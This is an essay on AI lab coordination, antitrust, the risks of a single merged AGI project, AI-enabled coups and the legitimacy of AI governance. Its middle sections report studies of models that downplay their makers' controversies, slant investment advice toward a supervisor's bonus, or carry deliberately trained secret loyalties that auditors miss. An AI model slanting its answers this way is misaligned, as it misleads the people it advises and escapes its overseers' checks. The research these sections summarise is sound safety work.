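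On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to improve their competing products more slowly (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs' case rests almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written in an essay that certain conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the response as an acceptance. They also argue that the companies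 wouldn't have talked about a waiver unless they knew they were coordinating.

The lawsuit's weak point is that saying the industry should slow down is different from agreeing on what each company will do. OpenAI presented a large set of new products eleven days after the filing. But a lawsuit can deter cooperation even if it fails. A race to the top depends on companies encouraging their rivals to copy their safety practices, and if courts accepted the plaintiffs' reasoning, a company that did this publicly might be creating evidence against itself.

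#### Exemption or guidance

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust law may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, including joint testing, information sharing and resource pooling. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. As a smaller step, described in Lawfare, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

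In November the Chamber, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts which policy they preferred. The most common answer was that companies need no antitrust exemption but that guidance would help. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another said the best policy was to regulate AI in advance.

Guidance would reassure companies about government lawyers, but it would not prevent lawsuits by private plaintiffs such as the four consumers, or bind the courts. An exemption could do both. Neither guidance nor an exemption would change the law elsewhere, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, writes that the companies have nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver.

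#### Whether safety is a cover for a cartel

Some critics think the companies want an exemption for their own benefit. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. Gomez has his own interests here, since Cohere is a smaller competitor.

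The suspicion is reasonable. If all the leading companies slow down, each can spend less on new models and earn money from its existing ones for longer. Standards written by three market leaders may also be easy for them to meet and expensive for everyone else.

It is hard to tell from the pace alone whether companies are acting out of caution or greed. Gan's common rule sets the pace that maximises the labs' joint profit, so in his model a cartel would choose the same speed as a group of careful developers. An agreement would look like a cartel if it covered prices or if newcomers had to pass tests that the founders could avoid, and more like a safety agreement if outsiders could check that the companies were using the extra time for safety work.

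A law limiting the pace would avoid most of these difficulties, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with each other. The four plaintiffs stress that no agency had compelled the companies to slow down. A law would also bind Cohere, Amazon and others that did not sign the accord. But it would need support in Washington, where Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

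Merging wouldn't solve the antitrust problem either. Competition authorities review mergers, and a merger of all the frontier developers in the United States would end domestic competition. It would almost certainly need a special law, and Congress could instead pass a law limiting the pace of separate companies.

### Joining a rival that is ahead

OpenAI made a more radical promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it, because it was concerned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

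If every developer made and kept this promise, the race would end in a single project without a merger beforehand. A promise by only one developer does much less. In Armstrong's model with five teams, *e* = 1 and capabilities known to all, the leader is on average 1/6 ahead of the runner-up, and the risk of disaster is 83%. If the runner-up always withdraws, the leader's nearest rival is the third team, which is on average 1/3 behind, and the risk falls to 67%. But a promise by one particular team has this effect only when that team is second, so on average it lowers the risk only from 83% to 80%. With just two teams, the same promise would lower the risk from 67% to 33%, because the team that made it is behind half the time.

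#### What the promise leaves open

OpenAI's charter doesn't name anyone to decide whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious. OpenAI would have to decide this itself, and a decision in the rival's favour would end its own project.

The trigger is just as uncertain. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and people can disagree for years about whether such a system has an even chance of arriving within two years. The two-year figure is also only an example of what a trigger "might be".

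The promise applies only if the other project gets close before OpenAI does. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so when one is within two years of AGI, several others probably are too. OpenAI could say that it was just as close. The charter also commits OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", which makes it less likely to admit that it is clearly behind.

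"Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over chips, staff and model weights. Assistance that combined the two companies' work might need antitrust approval.

Someone could argue that Anthropic already meets the conditions. Its public model ranked first in early December 2026, and it presents itself as the careful developer. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also wrote in his comment on the July statement that frontier developers were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. OpenAI could reply that its own unreleased models are as good, or that Anthropic is not careful enough, and nothing in the charter would settle the argument.

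#### Whether the promise is still in force

*OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) compares OpenAI's charter with the new principles it published in April 2026, which do not mention stepping aside for another developer. OpenAI now expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further", which it could do while remaining a competitor.

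The reasoning has changed as well. The charter treats a race in the late stages of development as the main danger, and helping one good project finish first is a sensible remedy for that. The new principles warn against a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. Altman wrote that month that AGI makes people behave as if it were a "ring of power", and that the answer was for no one to have the ring. Someone who believes this has a reason not to help a rival finish first. But OpenAI also had more to lose by keeping the promise. In 2018 it had no obvious company to join, and by April 2026 Anthropic was worth about as much as OpenAI and competed with it directly.

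The old promise was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in mid-August 2026, and an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general requires OpenAI to publish the charter. That requirement does not oblige OpenAI to keep the promise, and the charter gives no one outside the company a way to enforce it, so a rival would be unwise to count on it.

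## Concentration of power in one project

Merging the frontier developers would end the race between them, but it would also give one organisation abilities that nobody else could check or match. Many critics of a single project consider this concentration of power its greatest danger. Solving alignment would not remove the danger, because an AI that reliably obeys its owners would carry out even their terrible orders.

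### What a merger takes away

In Forethought's paper on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that such a project would absorb its former competitors' resources. It would also no longer face competitors with the expertise to recognise misconduct and a reason to expose it. Competition also encourages developers to guarantee that their AI serves the public and not just its makers, since customers who doubt this can go elsewhere.

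Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, found that some AI models favour their own makers, a bias that is hard to detect without several developers to compare. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to play down their own makers' controversies more than other companies'. On a scale from 0 (impartial) to 1 (total favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.15. They found no evidence of this bias in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google, and they don't know whether any company caused it on purpose. People would not notice the bias in ordinary conversations, because it shows up only when researchers compare how models treat different developers. A single project would have no similar developer to include in that comparison, and its users would have no rival's model to ask for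 a second opinion.

Access to advanced AI would probably get worse as well. A developer with competitors has to sell its better models fairly soon, or customers will buy from someone else. A single project could keep its best model to itself for as long as it liked. Hadshar and Davidson think this would greatly weaken everyone outside the project. They have in mind future AI that people could use to reshape their lives, not just better chatbots.

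Exclusive access to a dangerous capability is harder to keep when there are competitors. After Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* predicted that other developers would soon have similar abilities, and that open models eventually would too. But competition also gives more groups the chance to misuse such capabilities.

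Finally, a merged project would have closer ties to the government. Hadshar and Davidson expect any AGI project to work with the US government, but five companies would have to share the president's attention. With a single project, the government and the developer would depend on each other more, and neither would be well placed to restrain the other.

### How a small group could seize power

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) writes that governments depend on soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the state, and taxpayers to fund it, any of whom can refuse. Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but was giving his own views, fears that AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials, and that data centres could replace wages as a source of tax revenue. A government might then no longer need most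 people's consent, even if it still held elections.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. They describe three dangers:

- **AI that obeys only its leader.** A head of state or military commander replaces human staff with AI systems loyal to them personally, and no longer has to persuade anyone to take part in a coup.
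- **Secret loyalties.** The leaders of an AI project build systems that appear to serve everyone but covertly serve them. If the armed forces then adopt these systems, the project's leaders control part of the military without its knowledge.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in the project or the government have sole use of AI that is far better than humans at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. They use it to gain power step by step until nobody can stop them.

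A single project would make each of these easier, since a would-be dictator would need to control only one organisation. The report recommends that developers forbid their AI to help with coups, check it for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several parties. It also advises governments to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers, but a country with only one domestic supplier cannot do this if it does not trust foreign ones.

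*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a leading company or country could make a temporary advantage permanent without force, by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or using its influence to shape national and international rules.

AI staff might also favour their boss without anyone arranging it. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) had eight models advise a fictional company on its investments. Some models were told they reported to the chief executive, and others to the board or outside auditors. All were supposed to be objective. The chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if the company's operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was slightly above that target in half the trials and slightly below it in the other half, where cutting research or marketing could secure the bonus.

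When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an additional 8.1% of the budget, compared with 4.3% for models that reported to the auditors. This difference is only weak evidence of loyalty (*p* = 0.065 in a one-sided test), and three of the eight models did not recommend larger cuts to benefit the chief executive. A follow-up with four models gave a clearer result. They increased their recommended cuts by 12.2 percentage points when the bonus went to their own supervisor and by 4.2 points when it went to another executive. The models were small or fairly old, and giving a biased investment recommendation is far less serious than helping with a coup. But a model may give such advice without the worry about getting caught that a human employee might have.

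### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a *secret loyalty* if someone deliberately made it serve the interests of a particular person or group without disclosing this. A secret loyalty differs from misalignment because the system does what someone intended. It also differs from the bias that So and Imas measured, which can arise without anyone building it in.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that auditors who see only the models' answers can miss these loyalties. It also mentions a publicly available model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. This is probably xAI's Grok, since one of the news stories in Finke and Casper's study was about Grok looking up Elon Musk's posts before answering questions on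 Israel and Gaza.

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) worries most about states and the heads of AI companies, who may be able to get around their own company's monitoring. He expects the danger to become serious once AI can do AI research by itself, because a secretly loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors.

Still, he thinks secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment. Few people are likely to benefit from one, perhaps 25 counting only the most important, so auditors can test for loyalty to each by name. Different developers' models can also check each other's work. Misalignment might affect all the models because developers use similar methods, but one person is unlikely to have corrupted every company.

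Suppose each of three developers has a 5% chance of producing a secretly loyal system, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 14%, but the chance that all three do is 1 in 8,000. A single project with the same 5% risk would be the only frontier developer, so if it were compromised, nobody would have an equally capable system to check it with. As with misaligned systems, though, having several developers is safer only if they can stop each other's compromised systems in time.

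This defence also requires the developers to be close in capability. Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead as AI speeds up AI research, and weaker models might then fail to notice what the leader's system was doing.

### The verdict of Hadshar and Davidson

Hadshar and Davidson weigh concentration of power against racing and the theft of model weights:

| Factor | What one Western project would probably change | Why they might be wrong |
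|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | Less of it, but perhaps not much less | Regulation may fail to restrain separate developers |
| Racing with China | More of it | China may have too few chips to respond |
| Theft of model weights | Harder to carry out, but more attempts | Good security may be feasible for one project but not for several |
| Concentration of power | More of it, perhaps far more | Someone may find reliable checks on a single project |

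Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good. They expect it to bring little extra safety, because regulation could reduce racing between separate Western companies and China would probably respond to a merger by speeding up. They weigh this small benefit against the risk of a coup that leads to permanent dictatorship. They also fear a loss of pluralism. If only a few people have advanced AI, everyone else has less influence over the future, and humanity will probably explore fewer ways of living.

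The paper calls itself a rough research note and says it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Its strongest claim is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. It also says that how well people design and regulate AI development matters more than how many projects there are. A badly run single project could put a few people with friends in government beyond anyone's control, and badly regulated companies could waste time on pointless rules and still cause a disaster.

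Whether to merge AI projects depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many others do, and they have not modelled the trade-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merger would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth and add three percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of takeover is 10%, the merger removes two points of risk and adds three, but if it is 40%, the merger removes eight and adds three. The two effects balance at 15%, so people who disagree only about the risk of takeover could reach different conclusions about merging.

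### How much power a few companies already have

A merger adds less danger if power is already highly concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so the US government already has considerable leverage over most of the world's AI chips.

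According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Together with Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta, it probably used less than half. On these figures, a merger of all five would have created a project with at most three to five times OpenAI's computing power, and most of the world's supply would still have been outside it. The leading developers' share may grow a lot in the next few years.

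Some people think AI development will end in a single project whatever anyone does, so it would be better to start designing a good one now. Hadshar and Davidson disagree. They argue that rising costs reduce the number of developers, but that if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two developers can split the revenue and both still profit.

Hadshar and Davidson are more worried that an intelligence explosion could give one developer an overwhelming lead. To prevent this, a government could require the leading developer to accept outside oversight, to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell its competitors the weights of somewhat older models. These older models would be ones trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model, a measure that also counts improvements in methods. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules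 could make the risk of a decisive lead very low if governments implemented them well. But a government would have to impose them early, because the leader might later be too powerful for it to enforce them.

### Rules and rivals as checks

Rules could also limit a single project's power. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies adapt and sell its models, making it publish what its AI can do, and restricting its right to make money, lobby politicians or invest in the media. But they think such rules would be easier to undo than competition, because the rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". They have seen no plan that comes close to being robust enough.

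Ball similarly worries about what James Madison called "parchment barriers", limits on power that exist only on paper. Like Madison, he wants powerful people and organisations to restrain each other. But he does not want to decentralise AI as far as possible, because a world in which any malicious individual could easily kill thousands of people would not be free either.

Voluntary promises, such as OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a safer rival, are especially easy to abandon. A law is harder to ignore as long as courts and officials can enforce it against the project.

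Rules are also harder to abandon if they leave other people with capabilities of their own. The project can cut outside companies off in a day if they use its models only through its servers, but companies that hold copies of the weights keep the last model they received and can continue to study and sell it. However, each copy is another that somebody could steal, and the project could still refuse to share its next model, which would make the older copies matter less over time.

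Competitors are a stronger check in one respect, because the leaders of one company can't abolish another by changing their own rules. But competitors may be less independent than they look. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research on how dividing a country's armed forces makes coups harder. It argues that dividing control of AI helps only if no single coalition can disable every part of the system that could restore lawful control. Three developers that rent their chips from the same company would fail this test, because whoever controlled that company could shut down all three. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from a few large owners.

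Competitors may also give a government what another developer has refused to provide. Desmarais describes how Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its AI. The government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 28 February OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War, and some users left ChatGPT for Claude in protest. A project merged with the government could hardly have refused so publicly, and its users would have had no competing product to switch to. But Anthropic's refusal did not leave the government without an AI supplier, because that would have required all the capable developers to refuse.

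### Coalitions, collusion and conflict

Supporters of a joint project can reply that several governments would watch each other. Belfield prefers an allied partnership to a national project partly because a national project could undermine democracy at home, while an alliance would spread control. For example, if an American president tried to use the project's AI to stay in office illegally, the other members could object.

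Allied governments could enforce their objections only if they controlled something the project needed. If all the chips, staff and model weights were in the United States, the president would control the AI even if the allies had votes. The allies would have more leverage if each country hosted part of the computing power and no member could run the best model alone. Even then, the arrangement would mainly protect the member governments from each other. It would not protect countries outside the alliance, or the members' own citizens if their governments agreed to use AI to stay in power.

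Another reply is that several powerful developers might not restrain each other either. They could collude, as critics of a joint slowdown fear, or fight. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay from August 2026, argues that one person with an obedient superintelligence would be less dangerous than several rivals who each had one. The rivals' systems could all improve themselves and invent new weapons, so the balance between them would probably not last. Preventing attacks would require surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would have central power anyway.

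The essay also disputes that power corrupts. It argues that rulers have mostly become cruel because they feared rivals, needed other people's labour or land, and had advisers who lied to them. It claims that a completely secure ruler with an honest superintelligence would have none of these problems and would probably become a better person over time. The essay gives a 90% to 99% chance of a good outcome but admits that its predictions rest on little evidence. In the opposing essay, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey*, cousin_it doubts that most such rulers would think to ask their AI to help them improve morally.

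Even if secure power improved people, this would be a poor argument for a national project. An American project would still have to compete with China, and its leaders would face rivals at home. They would have great power without the security that is supposed to make it harmless, and the essay says that competition for power makes people worse. The estimate also leaves a 1% to 10% chance of a very bad outcome that might be irreversible.

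### The "ring of power"

*AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares a single successful AGI project to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner the power to rule the world and corrupts even people who want to use it for good. Cotton-Barratt mainly worries that if one organisation has powerful AI, everyone else lives at that organisation's mercy. He thinks this would be wrong even if the organisation treated them well, just as owning a slave is wrong even if the owner is kind. He does not think powerful AI is evil in itself.

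Cotton-Barratt also argues that most people behave reasonably well partly because they depend on others who can criticise them, refuse to work with them or stop them. He says power corrupts because someone with overwhelming power no longer has to listen. Another danger is that a single project would attract people who want power for its own sake. He thinks an international coalition would be better, but it might still lack legitimacy without the support and oversight of ordinary citizens, which would be hard to obtain if AI was advancing very fast. Several projects would reduce the danger, though even three would concentrate a lot of power. The essay is deliberately one-sided, and he accepts that a single project may still be the best available option.

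Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, writes in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that he used to think the best protection was for good people to get AGI first. He now expects the situation to be so chaotic that even they would be tempted to abuse their power. He proposes telling the public what the latest systems can do and letting outside scientists study them, while keeping the weights away from terrorists.

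Sam Altman wrote about a "ring of power" in an April 2026 blog post, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* explains that the "ring" meant the ambition of "being the one to control AGI", not AGI itself. To make sure that nobody has the ring, Altman suggested "individual empowerment and making sure democratic system stays in control", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Links Molotov Attack On Home*.

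If Altman is right, OpenAI should not try to become the only developer of AGI, or want to lead by so much that the others no longer matter. It would also have to give up some control over its own technology. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, promises to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", but a billion people could use OpenAI's models while OpenAI kept control of them. A ChatGPT user can't decide what OpenAI trains its next model to do, which models it keeps for internal use or whom it cuts off.

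Democratic control would address this, and the principles say AI companies should not make the key decisions alone. But they don't specify which decisions, who else should make them, or what happens if OpenAI disagrees with the result. They also allow for periods when OpenAI might have to give people less power for the sake of safety, and apparently let OpenAI judge when such a period has come. The embedded evaluators Altman has promised to admit could not overrule OpenAI.

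## What it means for a group to be benevolent

People who argue for a single project usually assume that a benevolent group would run it. The word "benevolent" covers four separate qualities. A group has *good aims* if it wants outcomes that are good for people outside it. It has *competence* if it judges the dangers correctly and can deal with them. It has *legitimacy* if it has a right to decide for others, on grounds they can accept. And it has *staying power* if it keeps its aims after it succeeds, when it has new staff, more money and fewer people who can stop it.

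A group may have any three of these four qualities without the fourth. For instance, a capable and lawfully elected government could run a project steadily for decades but lack good aims, because it uses the project only for its own citizens. AI companies provide real examples of the other failures.

### Three cases

OpenAI's founders wanted AI to benefit everyone, and thought that openness would help. Musk has said he wanted an open-source counterpart to Google's AI work, according to Fortune (2023). By April 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had come to think that publishing powerful future models would be irresponsible, though he said that openness keeps power from concentrating in the builders' hands (Stanford eCorner, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, 2023). Less than two years later Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its work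 closed, as Vice reported. Secrecy also suited OpenAI's business, so safety may not have been its only motive. Still, people who sincerely wanted a good outcome disagreed about whether publishing a powerful model makes the world safer or more dangerous, and some of them must have been wrong.

Anthropic is an example of a skilled team that nobody authorised. In a November 2025 interview, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, according to Fortune (2025), adding that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few people making such decisions. Anthropic's customers choose to pay for its models, but people who never use them would also suffer if one escaped human control. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned of a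 transfer of power from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals".

A group can keep a fair charter after its leaders lose their commitment to it, so a charter needs either people who still believe in it or outsiders who can enforce it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity and promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Several people who led its research at the time have since left, including Sutskever and Amodei. According to The Decoder, Amodei said he left because he no longer believed the company's leaders were sincere. He now runs a competitor, so his account is not neutral. But OpenAI left its promise to assist a safer rival out of its new principles, while keeping the charter on its website.

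### The common good principle

Bostrom's common good principle, that superintelligence should benefit everyone and follow widely shared ideals, is mainly a standard for aims. He argued that a project that builds superintelligence endangers everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk, so fairness requires that everyone share in the gains. He kept the wording vague and expected that people would later have to turn it into specific, checkable requirements.

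A version of the principle is among the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines from a 2017 conference. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher who attended, explained its purpose to Conn (2017) in *Joshua Greene Interview*. He thought the principle was fairly obvious, and that the important thing was to agree on it before anyone had a strong selfish reason to break it. He compared the situation to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that fair rules are the ones people would choose if they didn't know what position they would occupy. There is much less of that uncertainty in December 2026, when a handful of companies know they are ahead.

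Even people who accept the principle disagree about what is good. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* argues that the Asilomar list does not explain how to balance people's conflicting values. Unless developers are open about what their AI is for, the public has to trust them to settle those conflicts reasonably.

For example, two people could both sincerely say that they were serving all of humanity and still disagree about how fast to develop superintelligence. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that superintelligence might make it possible to prevent death from ageing, so people who care most about their own survival, or their family's, may want it soon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ten-year delay would lower the risk of human extinction by five percentage points. Among the eight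 billion people now alive, that would save 400 million lives on average. But about 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence could have saved them all, the delay would lead to 600 million deaths. Someone who counts only living people would then reject the delay, while someone who also counts future generations would insist on it.

### Three ways to handle disagreement

A project could try to be benevolent by doing only what almost everyone accepts. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn look for policies that people with very different moral views would all have more reason to support if superintelligence were coming. Sharing the gains is a good candidate. According to *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary of their paper, many values could be satisfied with a tiny share of a very large economy, and 0.00001% of GDP might be enough to give every human an income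 of $40,000. That would take an economy roughly 30 million times as large as today's, so the figure is no guide to the first years after AGI. Sharing also can't satisfy people whose values directly conflict, such as those who want to create digital minds and those who think nobody should. Some decisions, such as how fast to go, have no option that almost everyone accepts, and a project that waits for agreement on speed has in effect chosen to delay.

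A benevolent group could also put off the largest choices. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), part of the philosopher William MacAskill's series on an international project, suggests governing the project under a temporary arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years. The idea is that people would design a better permanent system after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. But somebody has to decide in the meantime which rules the AI follows and who may use it. By the time of the renegotiation, the project might also be so powerful that nobody could make it give anything up. Deferring decisions therefore works only if the project's good intentions are unusually durable, or if others keep enough power to hold it to the agreement.

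The third possibility is to let a representative body decide. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would create a council of 100 people from across the United States, who would serve for two years after three months of training. The council would select, but not write, three AI constitutions, which set out the principles a model should follow. AI companies would supply some of the candidate constitutions, and experts from government and industry would prepare the training materials, so the companies and the experts could influence the result before the council met. A national council would also have no mandate from people in other countries, who share the risk.

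A project needs different methods for different decisions. It needs little agreement to share basic gains widely, and it might be able to leave questions such as the rights of digital minds for later. But it cannot postpone deciding how much risk of disaster to accept while it builds the AI, and people will not agree on that. Realistically, either a representative body or the project's own leaders would have to make that decision.

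### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to study the dangers of superintelligence, used to complain that there was "no good guy group in AGI". When an AI researcher asked him in 2017 what a good project would need, he gave six requirements, which he later published in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). He graded each from "token" upwards. Token security, for example, means that random people can't wander through the building. The table gives his standard for "adequate" and adds what an outsider could check.

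| Dimension | What counts as adequate | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is | Who is in charge, but not what they understand |
| Research closure | All staff agree to keep discoveries secret, and share them only with colleagues who need them | What the project publishes, but not what leaks |
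| Operational security | No major government could steal the AI unnoticed without an unusual effort | Only the thefts that become public |
| Common good commitment | The project aims in the long run at something like what humanity would want on reflection, and until then puts avoiding disaster ahead of its own good ideas | Promises, but not whether they are sincere |
| Alignment mindset | Someone who can invent deep new safety measures leads the technical work and has almost unlimited influence | Published research, if they are able to judge it |
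| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else | Released models and, roughly, computing power |

Outsiders can observe very little of this, and a project that does well on secrecy and security is harder to check on everything else. Yudkowsky points out that people without an alignment mindset have trouble recognising it in others, so a government choosing someone to run a project might mistake confident talk about safety for skill. Embedded evaluators could inspect the security and find out who can overrule whom, but they would need great expertise to judge the alignment work. The list is more useful to someone inside a project who is deciding whether to stay.

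The list also leaves out legitimacy, so a project could pass on all six dimensions without any authority from the public. Yudkowsky was wary of relying on votes because voters might decide that digital minds were not real people and so deny rights to almost everyone who would ever live.

He argued that if a project with adequate secrecy joins one with weaker secrecy, the combined project has the weaker secrecy, and that much the same is true of the other dimensions. Resources, however, add up. A merger of the American companies would therefore have more chips and researchers than any one of them, but would at first keep secrets about as poorly as the worst of them. It would probably still fall short of his two-year lead, since the best Chinese models are only months behind.

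Yudkowsky thought it would be excellent to have one major project that good people joined and that others thought it unwise to compete with. But he advised against trying to set up a global Manhattan Project, because he expected the attempt would only produce another dangerous competitor. He also feared that if such a project managed to align its AI, the people likely to command it could cause suffering on an enormous scale.

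### Who would want to lead

Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that getting a project with the right mindset "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares", a close colleague. He made a partial exception for one other researcher, Paul Christiano. He may have been right, but outsiders had no good way to tell, and others have been just as sure that they were the careful ones. Musk says he helped found OpenAI because Larry Page of Google was "quite cavalier" about the danger of AI. Amodei left OpenAI because he did not trust its leaders, then co-founded Anthropic.

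Each departure may have been justified, though people deceive themselves about their motives. Either way, distrust produced more competitors. Yudkowsky blamed Musk for starting an arms race just as Demis Hassabis was trying to build a safe lead at DeepMind. A single project would require people who have already refused to work for one another to accept the same steward.

The people most eager to lead may also be the least suitable. Some want power for its own sake, as Cotton-Barratt feared, and others are too optimistic. If a project has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, and several well-meaning candidates would each lead it only if they estimated the risk at less than 10%, whoever takes the job will have underestimated the risk by more than half. This is the unilateralist's curse applied to the choice of a leader. Some candidates take the danger seriously and want to lead because they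 think others would be worse, but they may still be too optimistic about their own project.

Amodei has said there was "a certain randomness" in who ended up running the leading companies, and that power became concentrated "almost by accident", as Fortune (2026) reported. That randomness did not remove this bias, because the people in contention had already decided to build AI. Having someone else appoint the leader would help only if that person could recognise a good one. A lottery among all citizens would remove the bias, but it would pick people who do not know how to run an AI project, so it is better suited to choosing the people who oversee one.

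### A coalition of democracies or a citizens' assembly

MacAskill's series at Forethought and the political theorist Hélène Landemore give different answers to the problem of legitimacy. Forethought considers what would follow if the first AGI project might become a de facto world government. In that case, it would prefer a coalition of democratic governments to a private company, because companies are not designed to hold political power and a chief executive could become a dictator. It would also prefer such a coalition to a global democracy, for three reasons:

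- The United States would have to give up a lot of power to a global democracy, and might build AGI alone instead.
- Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion is an increase of only about one.
- In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31% did.

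The series holds these views weakly and does not claim that a coalition is best overall.

The second reason depends on comparing group sizes by ratio. If the coalition represented 800 million people, including everyone else would add 7.2 billion, 72 times as many as going from one ruler to 100 million people. If left out, those 7.2 billion would bear the project's risks without a say in it. Forethought wants to give countries outside the coalition major benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty, partly so that they do not steal the model weights or attack. But it is hard to see what would make those assurances credible if the coalition became strong enough to break them safely. The coalition's own members are also a concern, since almost a third of their citizens in the survey were open to authoritarian rule. How the members would divide the votes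 is a separate design problem.

Landemore wants ordinary people to decide. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, first made the case for citizens' assemblies on AI. In August 2026 Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, set out a plan in three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots, which reach around a billion people each, to ask the public what AI should do and never do. This produces a draft global constitution for AI within months.
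2. People from many countries discuss and revise the draft online, with AI systems moderating.
3. Local and national assemblies debate the main issues, with referendums where possible. A global citizens' assembly, convened by the United Nations, then approves, changes or replaces the earlier text.

There is some evidence that parts of this can work. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner organisation collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them, which gave less biased answers than the standard version in some areas. In 2022 Meta held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reports that organisers were also setting up a global citizens' assembly by March 2025, at first on climate. None of these projects had power over whether a company trained its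 next model.

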